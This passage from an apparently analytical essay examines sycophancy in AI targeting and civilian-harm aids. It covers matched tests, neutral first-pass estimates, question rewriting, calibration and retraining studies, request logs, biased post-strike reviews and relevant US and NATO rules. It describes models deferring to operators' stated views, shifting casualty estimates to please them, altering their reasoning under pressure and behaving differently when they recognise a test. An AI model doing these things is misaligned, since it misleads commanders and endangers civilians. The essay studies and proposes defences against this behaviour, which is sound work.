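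McNemar's test also assumes that the files are independent, and 300 files from ten sites, with shared informants and images, might carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so the files should look like ordinary work. The comparison detects only drift within a conversation. If retraining has made the aid more confident with every operator, confidence rises in both the neutral and eager answers. To catch that, testers have to keep the files and compare the neutral answers from the old and new versions of the aid.

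### Estimating before the operator speaks

The most direct remedy is to get the estimates before the aid receives the operator's view. Software could send every nominated file to the aid with a fixed, neutral request and store the answer. The commander would then see the first answer beside the latest one, with a list of any evidence added in between. For the house, the commander would have seen that the estimates went from 75 percent and seven deaths to 90 percent and four deaths with no new evidence listed.

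The first answer needs to be stored outside the conversation, because having already answered does not reliably keep a model from changing its answer under pressure. In the image experiments by Islam and colleagues, answering before the pressure came made one model's answers more stable but not another's.

Crime laboratories have a similar problem with human examiners. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The examiners were told that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. Some laboratories now disclose context in stages, so that examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before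 they look at a suspect's, and record any later change. The experiment was tiny. It provides some evidence that context changes judgements, but it did not test whether staged disclosure prevents mistakes.

A targeting file can never be fully neutral, because an analyst chose what went into it and the nomination reveals a suspicion. Asking what a building is used for, instead of whether it is a command post, would help a little, as would mixing in files on ordinary buildings. The extra run takes little time or money. Officers must still be able to add what they know, so the rule should require a source for each revision rather than forbid revisions.

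Requests for a civilian-harm estimate should also leave out the casualty cut-off and any figure the planner expects. Yang recommends such "blind" prompts by default for checking texts for errors. They keep a stated number from biasing the model's answer, but they don't prevent its other mistakes. When given no number, GPT-5.4 still overcounted errors by an average of 7.3 per passage.

A headquarters could also send a file to a second cell, a small team that sees the evidence but not the first answer or the operator's messages. Putting a neutral request to the same model removes the operator's influence, but the model's other mistakes remain, so the team also needs people who examine the images and intercepts themselves. This takes a lot of staff time, but a force could avoid most of it by sending the cell only the files that crossed a limit after the operator wrote something. In the worked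 example, that means 30 files instead of all 84 that passed.

### Turning statements into questions

In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the operator's wording before the model answers. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements that asserted or denied the claim with varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two models rated the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

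Responses to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on this scale than responses to questions. This difference between two ways of writing does not measure how well the remedy works. To test the remedy, the researchers either told the answering model to restate the user's statement as a question and answer that, or had a separate model restate it so that the answering model received only the question. They compared both methods with an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". The table converts their statistical estimates into odds.

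| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score than any given level |
|---|---|
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | Divided by about 1.9 |
| Same model restates the statement as a question | Divided by about 2.6 |
| Separate model restates it | Divided by about 5.4 |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did.

Dubois and colleagues used single artificial messages and questions with no correct answers, so they leave open whether answers would stay accurate when messages are rewritten as questions. In targeting, rewriting could also discard evidence. "I watched the unit's commander walk in at 21:40" would become "Did the unit's commander walk in at 21:40?", which no longer reports what the operator saw. The rewriting software would have to separate what an operator saw from what the operator thinks, and a language model could get that wrong too.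 A request to write a strike justification is also hard to turn into a question, though the software could first send the model the question "Is the house a command post?" and attach the answer to the draft. The new-evidence version of the matched test would measure how often rewriting discards real evidence.

### Calibration and retraining

Calibrating a model to correct inflated confidence does little to reduce its deference to the user. Atwell and colleagues corrected models' starting probabilities against known outcomes, then multiplied the odds of each later answer by the same factor that the correction had applied to the starting odds. The models' answers came closer to Bayes' rule, but the extra shift towards the user's opinion barely changed, falling from 0.62 to 0.61 in log-odds for Llama 3.2 3B and staying at 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

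If the correction halves all the odds, the neutral answer for the house falls from 3:1 to 1.5:1, or 60 percent, and the eager answer falls from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or 82 percent. Eagerness still triples the odds. With this correction, an aid can therefore pass a calibration test on neutral requests and remain just as deferential as before.

The researchers also retrained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, in two ways. In one, they trained it on 600 of its own cases in which its probabilities had followed Bayes' rule most closely. The extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the total fell only from 1.12 to 0.78. An analyst using an aid retrained this way could still move the estimate by writing "the commander is sure" instead of "I am sure." When the researchers instead asked for each estimate five times, the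 total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

The other method trained the model to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to Bayes' rule. It cut the total shift from 1.16 to 0.70 with single answers and from 0.51 to 0.34 with repeated ones. This is encouraging, but one model of that size is weak evidence about the much larger ones that armed forces are adopting.

### Fixed inputs and a record of every request

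A force can avoid using a language model to calculate some numbers. In a civilian-harm calculation, ordinary software could take the floor area, building type and population density from maintained tables and apply the formula, leaving the model only to explain the result. The operator's wording then cannot change the estimate. The tables go out of date as families flee some streets and crowd into others, so named staff would need to be able to override an entry and give a source. Reviewers could then check whether overrides lower the estimate more often for strikes that the commander badly wants.

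A log of every request protects against an analyst who keeps asking until the model gives the answer they want. The log needs to appear in the summary, for example as "eighth run, earlier answers 71 to 83 percent", because a commander with only a few minutes will not open a separate file. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend both logs and readable records of the model's reasoning. The logged requests and answers are probably more useful than the reasoning, because a model pressed to change its answer often changes its reasoning to match.

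Headquarters could also fix the number of runs in advance and report the median. If one run in ten exceeds the threshold by chance, the median of five runs will exceed it less than 1 percent of the time, while the highest of the five will exceed it 41 percent of the time. Five runs take five times as much computing as one, but that expense is small compared with the cost of a strike. The median doesn't help if an eagerly worded message shifts all five answers.

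Logging may also lead some officers to move their requests to a tool that keeps no log, because records of the pressure they applied could later become evidence against them. Logging therefore works only if the logged system is the only way to enter an estimate into a target file.

### Training the people who use the aid

Kwik argues that user training has to accompany technical fixes, because design alone cannot fully remove sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also train the commanders who rely on the outputs and the technical staff who maintain the systems. Useful training would teach users to ask the system what a building is used for before saying what they think, and to leave the commander's wishes out of the request.

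Neither work reports a trial of such training. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some simulated users still became sure of false claims when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, which suggests that training has limits. A trial would be easy to arrange. Trainers could give matched files to officers who had and had not taken the course, then compare the messages they wrote and the estimates they accepted. The trial would also show whether any officers had learned which phrases shift the aid's estimates and were using them.

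### When post-strike reviews reward low estimates

Developers would normally correct a harm forecast by comparing it with what happened. If reviews after strikes miss civilian deaths, this correction makes the forecast worse.

Suppose an accurate aid forecasts an average of seven deaths per strike, and seven people die on average. Reviewers who rely on aerial video find 40 percent of the dead, or 2.8 per strike. Against that count, the accurate aid seems to overestimate deaths by a factor of 2.5. A sycophantic aid that forecasts four deaths seems to overestimate by less, so a developer comparing the two would prefer the sycophantic one. If developers then adjust either aid to fit the reviewers' counts, it will forecast 2.8 deaths per strike.

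The forecasts could fall further. If a low forecast makes a thorough review less likely, reviewers will find a smaller share of the dead after the next strikes, and the next version will learn from even lower death counts. Target identification has the same weakness wherever a force records the people it kills as combatants by default. The matched test would not detect any of this, because the estimates fall under every wording.

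A better record requires information from outside the force. Suppose that for ten strikes a military review names 28 dead civilians, an outside group that interviews relatives names 50, and 20 names appear on both lists. The military found 20 of the 50 deaths on the outside list, which suggests that it finds about 40 percent of all deaths, so the total is about 28/0.40 = 70. Statisticians have used more elaborate versions of this method to estimate killings in Guatemala and Peru. The simple version assumes that the lists are independent. Deaths that are easy to discover tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, but it would still be far closer to the true total than 28.

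The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress established by law in 2022, is the US office best placed to organise such work, but it had only nine staff left by the end of September 2025. If each of them did nothing else and completed one full investigation a week, they would need more than two years to cover the 1,000 or more targets that US forces reportedly struck in 24 hours in Iran. They could cover a random sample of 50 in about six weeks. A random sample would also be better for correcting forecasts than a larger number of cases that reached investigators because somebody complained.

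### What the rules require

US policy does not yet clearly require a test like this for a targeting aid. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and, with some exceptions, a senior review of autonomous ones. It does not cover decision-support systems.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 begins to fill the gap. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard assessment framework for its AI models. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Sycophancy does not appear in the text, though a performance standard could easily cover it.

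| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The team exists |
| 1 January 2027 | The department has named organisations to lead on AI in each area |
| 1 June 2027 | The framework is complete |
| 1 January 2028 | The department has assessed all major AI systems |

A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year within the department, among other conditions. Maven would presumably qualify, but an aid that one headquarters built for 200 analysts would be exempt from the mandatory assessment, no matter how many strikes it influenced. Rosen and Anderson-Samways urge the Pentagon not to wait for the framework before funding more testing of systems that contribute to decisions about using force.

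Congress has considered closing the gap in the directive too. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to extend its policy to AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force. Section 1513 of the draft names target development and weaponeering, the matching of weapons to targets. It calls for operational testing proportionate to the risk, records that auditors can trace, and periodic review, but it doesn't mention sycophancy either. Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. These provisions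 could still be changed or dropped before a final act.

Section 1512 of the same draft aims to put new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and the testing it lists concerns security. A matched test could fit into that time. Three hundred files in five versions, with five runs each, come to 7,500 requests, which a model can answer in a day or so. Building realistic files would take longer, but a force could reuse them if it kept them secret from developers and replaced them from time to time.

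Published NATO and British rules do not appear to mention sycophancy. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for reliability, traceability and steps to reduce bias, and Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, sets out how its forces should manage such risks. Officials could interpret either document as requiring a matched test. Until the rules mention sycophancy, a buyer can require the test in the contract, along with a maximum deference slope, a limit on how many files may cross a threshold, and a retest whenever the supplier changes the model.
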